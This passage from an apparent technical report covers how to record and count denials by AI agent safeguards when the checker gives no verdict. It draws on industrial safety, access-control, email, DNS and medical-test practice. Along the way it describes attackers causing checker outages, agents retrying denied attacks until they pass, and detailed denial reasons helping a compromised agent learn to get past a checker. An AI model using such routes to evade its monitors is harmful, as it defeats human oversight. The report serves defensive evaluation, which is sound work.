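| Detected dangerous failures per million hours | 1 | 1 |
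| Undetected dangerous failures per million hours | 1 | 1 |
| Safe failure fraction | 75% | 94% |
| Probability of failure on demand, with yearly tests | 0.44% | 0.44% |
| Average time between spurious trips from safe failures | 57 years | 7 years |

The changed component is no better at responding to a real hazard, and it shuts the plant down eight times as often. Its SFF is higher only because the additional failures are safe ones.

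The higher figure can matter in practice because the standard, which grades safety functions from level 1 to level 4, uses the SFF to limit the level that a design may claim. According to the table in Lundteigen and Rausand's *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, a complex component with no backup may support level 1 with an SFF of 75% and level 2 with 94%. A PFD of 0.44% is already in the range for level 2. If this component were the whole system, the additional spurious trips would be enough to raise its hardware from level 1 to level 2.

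### Criticism, revision and defence

Lundteigen and Rausand (2006), in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements*, pointed out that designers could raise the SFF by adding safe failures, even in features that had nothing to do with safety. They thought this was probably unintended. As a possible replacement, they suggested dividing only the detected dangerous failures by all failures, so that adding safe failures would lower the score. In the example above, their measure falls from 25% to 6%.

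Later papers went further. Yoshimura and Sato (2008), in *Safety Achieved by the Safe Failure Fraction (SFF) in IEC 61508*, modelled the systems on which the SFF limits have the greatest effect. The limits reduced safety by a non-negligible amount in some cases, and any improvement elsewhere was negligible. They recommended suspending the limits. Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, accepted that a standard may need to limit how simple a design can be, but called the SFF "an unnecessary concept" for setting those limits.

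The 2010 revision of IEC 61508 removed one way to inflate SFF. Analog Devices' *Safe vs Dangerous* explains that a failure now counts as safe only if it trips the system or makes a trip more likely. Failures with no direct effect on the safety function are now left out of the calculation. In an example from Analog Devices' *50% Safe*, half of a component's failures have no effect, a quarter are safe, and a quarter are dangerous and undetected. Its SFF was 75% under the old rules and is 50% under the new ones.

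But the revision doesn't fix the problem in the table. If the 14 additional failures actually trip the plant, they still count as safe, and the SFF is still 94%.

The revision also added a route that doesn't use the SFF. A designer may take this route if the system has enough redundancy and there is adequate failure data from users, according to The Safety Critical Systems Handbook's *The 2010 Version of IEC 61508*. The process-industry standard deleted the term in 2016, according to the Handbook's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*. IEC 61508 itself seems likely to keep the SFF, since a draft of its third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), still has an annex on calculating it.

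The SFF also has reasonable defenders. A calculated PFD can be far too low, because the failure data are uncertain and the calculation may leave out design errors. The limits based on the SFF are meant to stop a designer from using such a figure to justify an overly simple system. exida, which certifies safety equipment, adds in *Back to Basics 15 Architectural Constraints* that the limits also let designers take credit for good practice such as automatic self-tests.

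In the post *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF*, an engineer at the chipmaker Analog Devices compares a very reliable component without self-tests to an unreliable one whose self-tests catch 99% of its dangerous failures. Both have the same rate of undetected dangerous failures, but only the second meets the safe failure fraction (SFF) requirement. The engineer still concludes that simple rules cannot cover every case and that the SFF may be "a good compromise".

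This defence depends on the SFF being an additional requirement. A designer with a high SFF must still meet the PFD target, so spurious trips can't make up for a system that misses too many hazards. An AI safeguard's catch rate is often reported without a separate measure of how many attacks the checker missed. If the catch rate includes default denials, it has the same fault as the SFF, because it rises when the checker fails more often.

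### What the analogy supports

The closest industrial equivalent of a default denial is a dangerous failure that the system detects and responds to by shutting down. In an AI safeguard, the checker fails, and the enforcement point detects the failure and blocks the action.

In industrial safety, a design can get credit for moving to a safe state after a detected failure, but the interruption can also count against it. Lundteigen and Rausand say that, in a system that must act often, engineers can leave detected failures out of the estimate of unreliability if the system moves to a safe state in time. Ye adds the same failures to the spurious trip rate when they shut the plant down.

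The analogy has limits. The PFD formula describes equipment that breaks and stays broken until someone finds the fault, but a classifier can miss attacks while working as designed, so its miss rate has to come from tests on labelled attacks. Demands on many industrial systems are also rare, less than one a year in the standard's low-demand category, so a spurious trip seldom coincides with a hazard. An AI safeguard may face attacks every day, and a long outage will probably coincide with some. Default denials are therefore more likely than most spurious trips to have prevented something.

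### The case for credit

The best reason to give credit is that the harm did not happen. If an agent was about to delete a company's customer database and a timeout stopped it, the company still has its database. A measure of how well the whole system protects people should include that result.

Failing closed is also a design choice, and whoever made it accepted its drawbacks. In the earlier example with 1,000 attacks, the fail-closed safeguard stopped 760 and the fail-open one stopped 560, although both had the same checker and the same outage. The 200 additional attacks failed because the designer chose a different default. If no measure recorded that difference, a team would have no numerical reason to choose the safer setting.

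Credit for the denial belongs to the enforcement point and the people who configured it. They had to make sure that a timeout, a broken connection and an unreadable reply all led to a denial, which takes work. The enforcement point detected that the checker had failed, which is different from detecting an attack.

### The case against credit

An operator who learns of an attack from a real detection can look for the source of a planted instruction, replace a stolen password or check what else the agent has done. A default denial after a timeout shows only that the checker was slow, so the operator doesn't know to take these steps, and the attacker may still have access to everything that made the attempt possible.

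Counting the denial as a catch makes this worse, because it also hides the outage. Hauge and colleagues separate the time when staff know a safety system is down from the time when they don't, since staff can take extra precautions only if they know. An operator who sees the number of "blocked attacks" rise has no reason to take those precautions.

The attack may also succeed later. If the agent in the example retries each of the 200 unjudged attacks after the checker recovers, a checker with a 70% detection rate flags 140 of them and allows 60. The number of attacks stopped then falls from 760 to 700 out of 1,000, the same as if there had been no outage.

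The result is the same if the outage continues and the agent keeps trying. With *u* for the no-verdict share and *r* for the detection rate among checked cases, each attempt succeeds with probability (1 − *u*)(1 − *r*) and ends in a default denial with probability *u*. If the agent retries after every default denial and stops after any verdict, the chance that the attack eventually succeeds is:

(1 − *u*)(1 − *r*) / (1 − *u*) = 1 − *r*

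The no-verdict share cancels out, so the outage only delays the attack. This calculation assumes that the agent never gives up and that each attempt is independent. Some agents will move on to other work, and a delay can help if somebody removes the malicious instruction in the meantime. But retrying is normal, and Claude Code advises it when its classifier is unavailable.

Denying by default also stops harmless work. In the earlier example, the outage blocked 2,000 harmless actions along with the 200 attacks. Some of those actions would only have been delayed, but an interruption can leave a job in a bad state, for instance if an agent has changed only one of two databases that must match. As with the railway, people may then finish the work by hand and make mistakes.

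Frequent interruptions can also lead users to turn the safeguard off. Ye warns that a high spurious trip rate undermines operators' trust and may lead them to bypass a safety function, temporarily or permanently. Ye is writing about industrial plants, and users of AI agents may be more or less patient than plant operators, but they can often switch off a check more easily, sometimes by changing one setting.

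With no retries, the outage in the example raised the share of attacks stopped from 70% to 76%, but the share would fall back to 70% if users turned the safeguard off for 8% of the time and attacks arrived evenly. Failing open during the same outage stopped only 56% of attacks, so failing closed would still stop more unless users turned the safeguard off for more than about a quarter of the time. This is a fairly good argument for failing closed, though the small and easily lost gain is a poor reason to treat outages as a benefit.

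### When the attack causes the outage

So far, the outage has coincided with an attack by chance, but an attacker may also cause it, for example by overloading a service the checker depends on. The default denial is then a consequence of the attack, so it may seem odd to say that the safeguard detected nothing.

How much credit the denial deserves depends on the attacker's goal. If the attacker wanted to get a harmful action past the checker, failing closed stopped the attempt, so the denial counts as prevention.

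If an attacker's aim was to stop people from working, the default denials are the harm. Disabling the checker for an hour makes the safeguard refuse everything that needs approval. If a report counted those refusals as blocked attacks, the safeguard would appear to perform best while the attack was succeeding. Failing closed may still have been the right choice, but the report should record the hour as a loss of service.

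An attacker might also want to push cases toward a weaker check. Some safeguards ask a person when the checker is unavailable, and that person may approve what the checker would have denied. Asking the person therefore deserves no credit by itself, and any credit should depend on the person's decision.

The checker did not identify the harmful action in any of these cases, and the person reading the log may never learn that there was an attacker.

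A missing verdict can still be useful evidence. In BioFirewall's test, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to assess sequences standing in for toxins about four times as often as harmless ones. But if only 1% of sequences were hazardous, about 96% of the refusals would still be for harmless ones, so a refusal is a reason to investigate a sequence but doesn't establish that it is hazardous.

A team could build a second checker that looks for suspicious patterns of failure, such as repeated missing verdicts in one user's sessions. If that checker flags a case as a probable attack, its verdict can count as a detection, but the original denials still count as default denials. The team would need to measure the checker's false-positive rate separately, including during ordinary outages, when many innocent users will show the same pattern.

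Deliberate outages also make the usual estimates less reliable, because the checker then fails more often on attacks than on harmless cases. If attackers can prevent a verdict on half of their attempts and the checker flags 70% of the rest, the detection rate among checked cases stays at 70%, but the detection yield falls to 35%. A high rate among checked cases is therefore weak evidence of protection when attackers can choose which cases receive a verdict.

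Industrial standards offer limited help here. PFD calculations usually assume that hardware fails at random and at a steady rate, which poorly describes an attacker who chooses when to act. According to its scope, the third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) sets requirements for malicious action only in hazard and risk analysis, and refers readers to separate security standards for the rest.

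### Where a default denial may count

A measure of the whole system, such as an attack success rate, may count a default denial of an attack as a failed attack, but only if the harm has not occurred by the end of the test. An attack that is denied at first and works on a retry counts as a success. The default denial may also count in the block rate.

A denial caused by a failure may not count as a catch in either detection measure, or as a false positive if the action was harmless.

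Every default denial should also count as an interruption, whether or not the action was harmful. This is the AI equivalent of including detected failures in the spurious trip rate. If outages improve a team's prevention results, they will then also raise its interruption count.

In live use, an operator may be able to count only the interruptions with confidence. Attacks in a test are labelled, so an evaluator knows which default denials prevented harm. An operator usually has no such labels. The operator can report that the safeguard denied 2,200 actions while the checker was unavailable, but not how many were attacks.

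## What should the record of a denial say?

An operator can separate default denials from real blocks only if the safeguard records the difference when it denies the action. In the earlier example with harmless traffic, only 720 of the safeguard's 2,920 denials followed a verdict. If the log holds 2,920 lines that read only "denied", nobody can recover that split later. Matching denials to the outage by time would not help much, because the checker still answered 80% of requests during the outage. Running the checker again on the stored requests would produce new verdicts, but would not show whether it answered the first time.

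Engineers working on access control, email and domain names have also had to distinguish a negative answer from a failure to get an answer. Their formats include most of the fields that an AI safeguard needs to record a denial.

### Four answers behind one refusal

XACML is a language for writing access rules, published by the standards body OASIS. It separates the policy decision point, which compares a request with the rules, from the policy enforcement point, which grants or refuses access. These are the checker and the enforcement point in this report.

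The decision point returns one of four values. *Permit* and *Deny* are verdicts. *Indeterminate* means the decision point could not evaluate the request, for example because a network error stopped it from fetching a policy or the request lacked a necessary detail. *NotApplicable* means the decision point has no policy covering the request.

A "deny-biased" enforcement point, which is fail-closed, grants access only after a Permit. It must refuse even then if the Permit comes with an obligation it cannot carry out, such as emailing the owner of a file. A refusal can therefore follow any of the four values, but only Deny is a finding against the request. To distinguish these cases, the log needs one field for the value the checker returned and another for what the enforcement point did.

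NotApplicable is the hardest value to classify. The decision point is working but has no rule that covers the request, so somebody has to write one, and neither a retry nor a restart will help. It is best treated as a no-verdict case with its own cause. A policy author who wants to refuse everything not listed can add a final rule that does so, and the decision point will then return Deny.

OASIS also defines status codes for the causes of errors, such as a missing attribute, a syntax error or an internal processing error. But the status is optional, and the decision point may withhold the details of an internal error from the enforcement point for security reasons. The decision point then has to log the cause under an identifier that both components share. A newer OASIS draft, ACAL, keeps the same four decision values.

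### Rejected email

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets the owner of an internet domain publish a list of the servers that may send email in its name. A receiving server fetches the list through the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names, and looks for the sending server on it. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)*, defines seven possible results. The receiving server may reject the message after any of these three:

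| Result | Meaning | Recommended reply if the server rejects the message |
|---|---|---|
| fail | The owner's list excludes the sending server | 550 5.7.1 |
| temperror | The lookup timed out or failed, and a later attempt may succeed | 451 4.4.3 |
| permerror | The owner's list contains an error that the owner must correct | 550 5.5.2 |

A reply code that starts with 4 means the sender can try again later, and one that starts with 5 is final. This works well for the sender but is a poor basis for counting, because "fail" and "permerror" share the code 550, and the receiving server adds the longer code that distinguishes them only if its software supports it. In a log that keeps just the first three digits, a typing mistake in a domain's list looks the same as a forged sender. A record should therefore state separately whether a retry could help and whether the message was judged at all.

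Kitterman also recommends writing the result into the message's header, whether or not the receiver acts on it. One form of the header includes the sending server's address and other inputs, so that somebody can reconstruct the check. It also has an entry called "problem" for error details. This is useful to a fail-open receiver, whose delivered mail would otherwise show no trace of a failed check. A malicious domain can publish a list designed to exhaust the receiver's lookups, and a receiver that accepts mail after a "temperror" may then accept a message it would have rejected. The headers would at least show that the errors came from one domain.

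### One DNS error for forgeries and outages

A resolver is a server that looks up internet names for users. Many resolvers also detect forged answers by checking their digital signatures, under a scheme called DNSSEC. When that check fails, the resolver replies SERVFAIL ("server failure"), the same reply it gives when it cannot reach the servers that hold the answer.

The ambiguity weakened the protection itself. Kumari, Hunt and colleagues (2020) explain in *Extended DNS Errors* that a program that receives SERVFAIL can only ask its next resolver. If that resolver does not check signatures, the user may receive the forged answer that the first one caught. They cite an estimate that about 11% of clients move on to the next resolver after a failed signature check.

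Their standard adds a numbered cause to the reply. Code 6 means that the signature check failed, code 22 that the resolver could reach none of the responsible servers, and code 23 that a network error occurred. Several other codes describe distinctions that an AI safeguard also needs:

- Code 7 marks an expired signature, which may be a sign of neglect and not of forgery.
- Codes 15, 16 and 17 all mark a name on a blocklist. They differ in who required the block: the resolver's operator, an outside authority or the user.
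- Code 13 means that the resolver is repeating a stored failure. Ten SERVFAIL replies may therefore come from one failed lookup.

The number is for software, and any accompanying text is for people. An AI safeguard should likewise record a code for software and a separate message for people, because a count based on the wording of messages breaks whenever somebody rewrites them.

Causes are easily lost in transit. A server drops these codes before other data when its reply is too long, and an intermediate server need not pass them on. An attacker may also be able to forge them, so Kumari and colleagues allow their use for diagnosis only and forbid software to change how it processes a reply because of them. The equivalent rule for a safeguard is that a reported cause may explain a denial but must never turn it into an approval.

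Detailed causes can also help an attacker. One of the DNS codes may reveal that a name is on a blocklist, and an agent under an attacker's influence could use precise reasons to learn how to get past a checker. A safeguard can keep the full cause in its log and give the agent a shorter version.

### Counters in running systems

Envoy is a proxy, a program that passes network requests between services, and it can ask an outside service to authorize each request. Envoy's *External Authorization* lists five counters for this check:

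| Counter | What it counts |
|---|---|
| ok | Responses from the filter that runs the check |
| denied | Responses in which the authorization service denied the request |
| error | Errors in contacting the authorization service |
| failure_mode_allowed | Requests that met an error and went through because the operator had chosen to fail open |
| disabled | Requests that went through unchecked because the filter was off |

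No counter here records default denials directly, but subtracting "failure_mode_allowed" from "error" should give their number if each failed request adds exactly one error. For example, if there were 200 errors and the proxy let 150 of those requests through, it issued 50 default denials. The "ok" counter's name suggests that it counts only allowed requests, but its description could include denials, so an analyst should check which is true before using it to calculate verdict coverage.

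Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, can call an outside service, known as an *admission webhook*, to approve or reject a change before accepting it. It counts webhook rejections in one metric, with a label for the type of error. The value "no_error" means that the webhook itself rejected the change. The value "calling_webhook_error" means that Kubernetes rejected the change because the call failed or timed out and the administrator had chosen to fail closed. A third value covers faults inside the Kubernetes server. The label separates real rejections from outages, but a chart that shows only the total combines them.

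Counters like these use few resources and work well for alarms. But they don't identify individual requests, so reviewers can't use them to look up a denied action, decide afterwards whether it was harmful, or notice that 50 denials came from one program trying 50 times.

### A third state for AI agents

Bhardwaj and colleagues check each action of an AI agent against a written contract and use the "unevaluated" status mentioned earlier when the check reaches no verdict. A record with only two values cannot work because it would have to count these actions as either compliant or violations, which changes the compliance rate. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, the check returns no verdict on 200 of them, and 720 of the other 800 comply. The compliance rate among evaluated actions is 90%. Counting the 200 as compliant raises it to 92%, and counting them as violations lowers it to 72%.

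If the log records the 200 actions as violations, the agent looks much worse than it was, while the checker looks better because it appears to have caught 280 violations instead of 80. Neither value is safe for every later use of the log, whereas a third value lets the analyst decide how to count those actions.

Their software gives every verdict an explicit field recording whether the evaluation took place, and an automated test confirms that an unevaluated contract never counts as either outcome. An earlier version had a related fault. Two parts of the software stored the same information in different structures, so a rule that worked during enforcement failed to look up its data during measurement. The software silently recorded that failed lookup as a judgement of "false", and one contract produced two compliance rates.

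### Tampered, stale or late

A verdict can also lose its value with time. In *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), Nikou, Kekatos and colleagues studied an emergency vehicle that requests a green light from a roadside computer. The computer checks that the vehicle's unit is registered, and then that the computer's own software is intact. This second check relies on *attestation*, in which a machine produces evidence of the software it is running. The system refreshes this evidence every two seconds, so the evidence is always somewhat old. The computer also has to decide quickly, before the vehicle reaches the junction.

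They replace "permit" and "deny" with four outcomes:

- **PERMIT:** the software is intact, the evidence is fresh enough and the decision is in time.
- **DENY-INTEGRITY:** a check found an unregistered unit or modified software.
- **DENY-STALE:** the last check found nothing wrong, but its evidence is now too old.
- **DENY-LATE:** the evidence is good, but the decision missed the deadline.

Only DENY-INTEGRITY means that the check found something wrong. The stale and late outcomes are default denials, since no usable judgement was available when the decision was made. An ordinary yes-or-no gate hides stale evidence differently, because it reads the last result and lets the vehicle through. A safeguard that reuses earlier verdicts should therefore record the age of the evidence for allowed actions too.

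A denial can have two causes even when its label records only one. Suppose a decision is due within two seconds of the request, and the evidence may be at most two seconds old. The decision takes 2.5 seconds, and the evidence was already one second old when the request arrived, so it is 3.5 seconds old at the decision. Both limits have been exceeded, but the rules test freshness first, so the outcome is DENY-STALE. An engineer who sees that label might refresh the evidence more often, but this would not fix the problem, because even evidence created at the moment of the request would be 2.5 seconds old at the decision. Nikou and colleagues prove that, with periodic evidence, DENY-LATE can never appear if the age limit is no longer than the deadline. Recording both the evidence's age and the decision's delay would show that the decision was slow.

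Their evidence for the outcomes is uneven. They tested the two integrity failures, a rogue vehicle unit and a modified roadside computer, on real hardware, but they derived the stale outcome by calculation and never observed it. Their rule for recording unavailable evidence times is still worth copying. They log the time as missing, because filling in the current time would give the evidence an age of zero and make the least certain cases look the freshest.

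### The minimal record

Seven fields are enough to separate default denials from verdicts. Suppose an agent asks to upload a customer file to an outside server, and the checker times out. When the agent asks again, the checker denies the upload. The agent then asks to run the project's tests, and the checker allows it.

| Field | Timeout | Genuine block | Allowed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case identifier | Case 17, attempt 1 | Case 17, attempt 2 | Case 18, attempt 1 |
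| Checker called? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verdict | None | Deny | Allow |
| Cause of missing verdict | No reply within the time limit | – | – |
| Enforced outcome | Denied before it ran | Denied before it ran | Ran |
| Component that decided | Enforcement point, by default | Classifier | Classifier |
| Retry link | None | Repeats attempt 1 | None |

A log of outcomes alone would show two identical denials. The verdict field shows that only the second can be a detection, and only if the upload was harmful. The safeguard usually can't determine that at the time, so the record has no field for it. A reviewer can use the case identifier to add the answer later.

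The field that records whether the checker was called distinguishes an outage from an action that was never sent to the checker. Envoy's "disabled" counter covers one such case. Another is an unattended agent that denies actions because nobody is there to approve them. Some safeguards may also stop calling a checker that has just failed several times. Those denials should be counted as part of the outage, so the safeguard should record that it skipped the call because of an earlier failure.

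The cause of a denial should come from a short fixed list that includes "unknown". Claude Code already distinguishes many causes in its messages, so the information often exists and only needs its own field.

The enforced outcome should also show whether the denial came before or after the action. Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish a denial before an action, which stops it, from a denial afterwards, which only withholds the result. If the agent has already deleted a database, withholding the confirmation does not prevent the deletion. "Component that decided" identifies the classifier, written rule, person or default setting behind the outcome, so that a team does not credit one component with another's decision.

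Investigators will need more than these seven fields. For a denial that rests on an access rule, Liu requires the record to identify who made the request, the operation, the resource, the decision and the reason. If the request failed before the system had established the caller's identity, the record must state that explicitly instead of giving a placeholder name. A record of an earlier call cannot replace a missing record of a later one. Liu also keeps authentication tokens and protected content out of the new denial records, because including them would make the records a target.

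Allowed actions need records too, because every rate needs a denominator. One of Liu's two strongest controls met the logging standard for all 18 attacks but only 21 of 25 legitimate tasks, because some ordinary successes produced no detailed record. Full logging adds overhead, but it was modest here. That control wrote 10,003 audit records over 1,000 workflows, and its memory use grew by 7.7 MB.

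Even a careful log is weak evidence of whether an attack was prevented. In one of Liu's tests, a simpler control returned an empty response to a request that used a revoked permission. The protected data stayed safe, but the control left no adequate record of the attempt. Scoring from denial records alone would have counted this as a successful attack. An evaluator should use effects, such as changed files or sent messages, to establish what happened, and use the log to find out why.

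### Counting retries

An action that is denied by default may be retried, so one action can add many denials to the log. Suppose 20 actions arrive during an outage. The check on each action times out five times and returns a verdict on the sixth attempt. The checker allows 16 of the actions and denies 4.

| | Counted by attempt | Counted by case |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 120 | 20 |
| Default denials | 100 | 20 cases had at least one |
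| Denials by verdict | 4 | 4 |
| Share denied | 87% | 20% at the last attempt |
| Share with a verdict | 17% | 100% |

Both columns are correct. The first shows the load on the checker and how often the agent was refused, while the second shows what finally happened to the actions. But it would be wrong to say that the safeguard "blocked 104 actions", since there were only 20 actions and 16 of them ran. Retries can also inflate the count of genuine blocks if an agent repeatedly requests the same forbidden upload.

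Grouping records can shrink a data set. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran one part of their experiment twice and found 929 records on disk. Of these, 212 repeated a task that already had a record, so they kept the later result for each repeated task and analysed 717 tasks.

The record should keep every attempt at an action, with its own verdict and outcome, and leave grouping the attempts to the analysis. If it kept only the last result, an upload that ran on the second attempt and was denied on the third would appear as denied, even though the data had already left. An action that ran on any attempt should count as having run, and an action that the checker flagged once and allowed later should not count as prevented.

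The retry link is also the hardest field to fill in. If the enforcement point repeats a request itself, which XACML permits, it can link the two attempts. But an agent may reword the command, choose another tool or return to the task an hour later. Matching on identical text would miss most of these retries. Matching on caller, operation and resource, all of which Liu already requires in a denial record, would catch more of them but could also merge two separate attacks on the same file. An agent could also split one refused upload into ten smaller ones, which a strict rule would count as ten cases and a loose rule as one. Evaluators should choose the matching rule before they see the results and publish it with the counts.

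## Which rates should be reported, and how should missing verdicts enter them?

With records like these, an evaluator who knows which cases were attacks can sort every case by what it was and what the checker returned. In the earlier example, 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless cases went to a checker that gave no verdict on 20% of them:

| | Flagged | Cleared | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
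| Harmful | 560 | 240 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 160 | 7,840 | 2,000 | 10,000 |

The table leaves out what the enforcement point did, so it would look the same for a fail-open safeguard. A checker that can refer cases to a person needs a fourth column for referrals, because CASCADE's results depended heavily on whether referrals counted as flags.

### Six rates and who needs them

| Rate | In the example | Question it answers | Who needs it |
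|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict coverage | 8,800 of 11,000 (80%) | How often does the checker answer? | Engineers who run the service |
| Detection rate among checked cases | 560 of 800 (70%) | How well does the checker recognise the attacks it judges? | People who build or choose the checker |
| Detection yield | 560 of 1,000 (56%) | How many attacks produce a real alert? | Staff who respond to incidents |
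| False-positive rate | 160 of 8,000 (2%) | How often does the checker misjudge harmless work? | People who set its threshold |
| Default-denial rate on harmless cases | 2,000 of 10,000 (20%) | How much harmless work do outages stop? | Product teams and users |
| Prevention rate | 760 of 1,000 (76%) | How many attacks did no harm? | Whoever decides whether to deploy the system |

Reports should give verdict coverage separately for attacks and harmless cases. Most cases are harmless, so a checker that returned a verdict on every harmless case and on no attacks would still have an overall coverage of 91%.

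The detection yield is the product of the coverage on attacks (80%) and the detection rate among checked cases (70%). Separating these factors helps a team decide what to fix. Ending the outage would raise the yield from 56% to 70%, while a perfect classifier with the same outage would raise it to 80%.

The prevention rate is the only one of the six that an evaluator cannot calculate from the table and the default setting. Calculating it as 76% means assuming that every denied attack stayed denied and every cleared attack caused harm. In practice, some denied attacks succeed on a retry and some cleared ones fail, so the evaluator has to check the effects when the test ends.

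### How medicine handles a test without a result

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades, because some scans are too blurred to read and some samples contain too few cells to analyze. They usually compare a test's results with a reference standard, the best available way to establish who has the disease, in a two-by-two table. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill patients who test positive, which corresponds to a detection rate. *Specificity* is the share of healthy patients who test negative, or one minus the false-positive rate.

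A result that is neither positive nor negative fits none of the four cells in that table. *Intermediate, indeterminate, and uninterpretable diagnostic test results* (Simel, Feussner and colleagues, 1987) objected that investigators either dropped patients with such results or put them in cells where they did not belong. It proposed expanding the table to six cells, a form now often called a 3-by-2 table. The table of attacks and harmless cases above has the same form.

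The paper's title names three kinds of diagnostic test result. An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not meet minimum standards. An intermediate result makes disease more likely than a negative result would, but less likely than a positive one. An indeterminate result does not change the probability of disease.

Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues (2013), in *Diagnostic accuracy studies*, make a simpler distinction between invalid and valid inconclusive results. A contaminated urine sample gives an invalid result, and a fresh sample may give a conclusive one. A reading between normal and abnormal is valid, and repeating the test should give a similar reading. For an AI checker, a timeout or an unreadable reply is invalid, while a score close to the threshold is valid but inconclusive.

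They would keep invalid results out of the main table and list them beside it with their causes. The six-cell version seems better for a safeguard. A doctor can often repeat a spoiled test before deciding on treatment, but an enforcement point has to allow or deny the action, and its default denials affect users immediately.

STARD, the reporting guideline for such studies, covers most of what a reader needs. The checklist in *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) has 30 items. Under item 15, researchers report how they handled indeterminate results, and under item 16, how they handled missing data. Other items call for a diagram of how participants moved through the study, a cross-tabulation of test results against the reference standard, and a measure of precision such as a 95% confidence interval. EQUATOR Network's *15. Indeterminate results*, which explains item 15, also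 encourages researchers to report how often such results occurred and why. It notes that some studies have reported frequencies as high as 40%.

Many researchers do not comply with STARD. Shinkins and colleagues collected 22 reviews that had checked published studies against its earlier edition, and only 400 of the 1,156 studies (35%) had explicitly reported inconclusive and missing results. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* examined 114 accuracy studies published in European Radiology in 2015 and 2019, and fewer than 20% met item 15. A checklist for AI safeguards would probably need somebody, such as a journal or a customer, to enforce it.

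### Four ways to count an unreadable scan

An evaluator can exclude unreadable results, count them all as positive, or count them all as negative. A fourth option is the *intention-to-diagnose* rule, which always counts an unreadable result against the test, as a false negative if the patient has the disease and a false positive if not. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends this rule to avoid overstating accuracy.

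In a 2012 BMJ meta-analysis, Georg Schütz and two colleagues measured how much the choice matters. They assessed coronary CT angiography, a scan that looks for narrowed heart arteries, against conventional angiography as the reference standard. Schütz's thesis on the same work, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise* (2013), reports that the 120 eligible studies handled unreadable scans in very different ways. Only 26, with 2,298 patients, gave enough detail to fill in both a four-cell and a six-cell table.

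The pooled sensitivity of those 26 studies was 98.2% when unreadable scans were excluded and 92.7% under the intention-to-diagnose rule. A positive scan multiplied the odds of disease by 9.1 in the first analysis and 4.4 in the second.

*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* (Ma, Suri and Chu, 2014) reanalyzed the same 26 studies under all four treatments. The last two columns apply the same treatments to the 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless cases.

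| Treatment of missing results | CT sensitivity | CT specificity | Attacks counted as caught | Harmless cases counted as cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out | 98.0% | 87.4% | 70% | 98% |
| Count as positive | 98.1% | 75.9% | 76% | 78.4% |
| Count as negative | 91.7% | 89.0% | 56% | 98.4% |
| Intention to diagnose | 91.7% | 76.2% | 56% | 78.4% |

A team that counts default denials as catches is using the second treatment. For the scans, this treatment raised sensitivity by only 0.1 points, because the scan missed very few ill patients, but it lowered specificity by 11.5 points. The unreadable scans would barely have shown in a study that reported only sensitivity. Similarly, when the checker is good, an outage barely shows in a test made only of attacks.

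The share of alarms that are correct can fall much further. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography* reports on candidates for heart valve replacement, in whom 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. Including those vessels cut overall accuracy from 87% to 66% and the share of positive results that were correct from 56% to 27%, while the share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%. These figures are consistent with every unreadable vessel being counted as positive when only about eight of the 78 were diseased.

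For an AI safeguard, the intention-to-diagnose rule is a fair test of a claim about the checker, because it doesn't count missing judgements as correct. It is too harsh as a description of the whole safeguard. The rule counts all unjudged cases as failures, even though a fail-closed safeguard does stop the 200 unjudged attacks, at least at first, and a fail-open one does let the 2,000 unjudged harmless cases through. Reporting separate rates avoids this problem and also distinguishes outages from misjudgements, which the rule merges.

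### When leaving out missing verdicts is fair

Schütz and colleagues concluded that leaving out unreadable scans makes a test look better than it is. Ma and colleagues replied that this depends on why the results are missing. Leaving them out gives an unbiased sensitivity if, among ill patients, a scan is equally likely to be unreadable whether it would have found the disease or missed it. Statisticians call results *missing at random* if the chance that a result is missing depends only on things the researcher has observed, such as whether the patient is ill.

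Ma and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data. In one scenario, the true sensitivity was 70% and 20% of ill patients had no result, the same figures as for the attacks in the example. Leaving out the patients with no result gave an estimate within about 0.1% of the truth. The intention-to-diagnose rule gave an estimate of about 55%, which is 21% too low.

The simulation shows that exclusion works when results are missing at random, but the researchers built in that condition, so the simulation cannot show whether real scans meet it. The two sides also measure different things. The 98% sensitivity applies to readable scans, while the 92% applies to all scans a doctor orders, readable or not. The corresponding figures for a safeguard are its detection rate among checked cases and its detection yield, which can both be reported.

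A difference in coverage between attacks and harmless cases need not bias the detection rate or the false-positive rate, but it does distort the share of flags that are correct. Suppose the checker returns a verdict on 50% of attacks and 80% of harmless cases. It then flags 350 attacks and 160 harmless cases, so 69% of its flags are correct, compared with 78% if it had judged every case.

Excluding a missing verdict is reasonable when the outage that caused it has nothing to do with the case, such as an expired login token that stops every request or a network fault during a scheduled test. In a study of CT scans for bladder cancer that Shinkins and colleagues discuss, the researchers excluded five of 747 scans because of technical failures. They had found these failures to be unrelated to the disease, and they still reported the number and the causes.

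Excluding cases without a verdict makes rates misleading when difficult cases are more likely to lack one. Shinkins and colleagues cite a heart ultrasound study in which the weight of the valve, which increases with calcium deposits, was related to whether anyone could interpret the image. An AI checker can likewise fail to return a verdict more often on long conversations, complicated actions or hostile text.

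Suppose 600 of the 1,000 attacks come in short conversations and 400 in long ones, and that every missing verdict belongs to a long one:

| | Attacks | Judged | Flagged | Detection rate among judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations | 600 | 600 | 480 | 80% |
| Long conversations | 400 | 200 | 80 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 560 | 70% |

The checker flagged 70% of the attacks it judged, as before. But if it would also have flagged 40% of the 200 long attacks it never judged, checking every attack would have caught 640 of the 1,000, or 64%. The 70% is too high because short attacks make up 75% of the judged cases but only 60% of all attacks.

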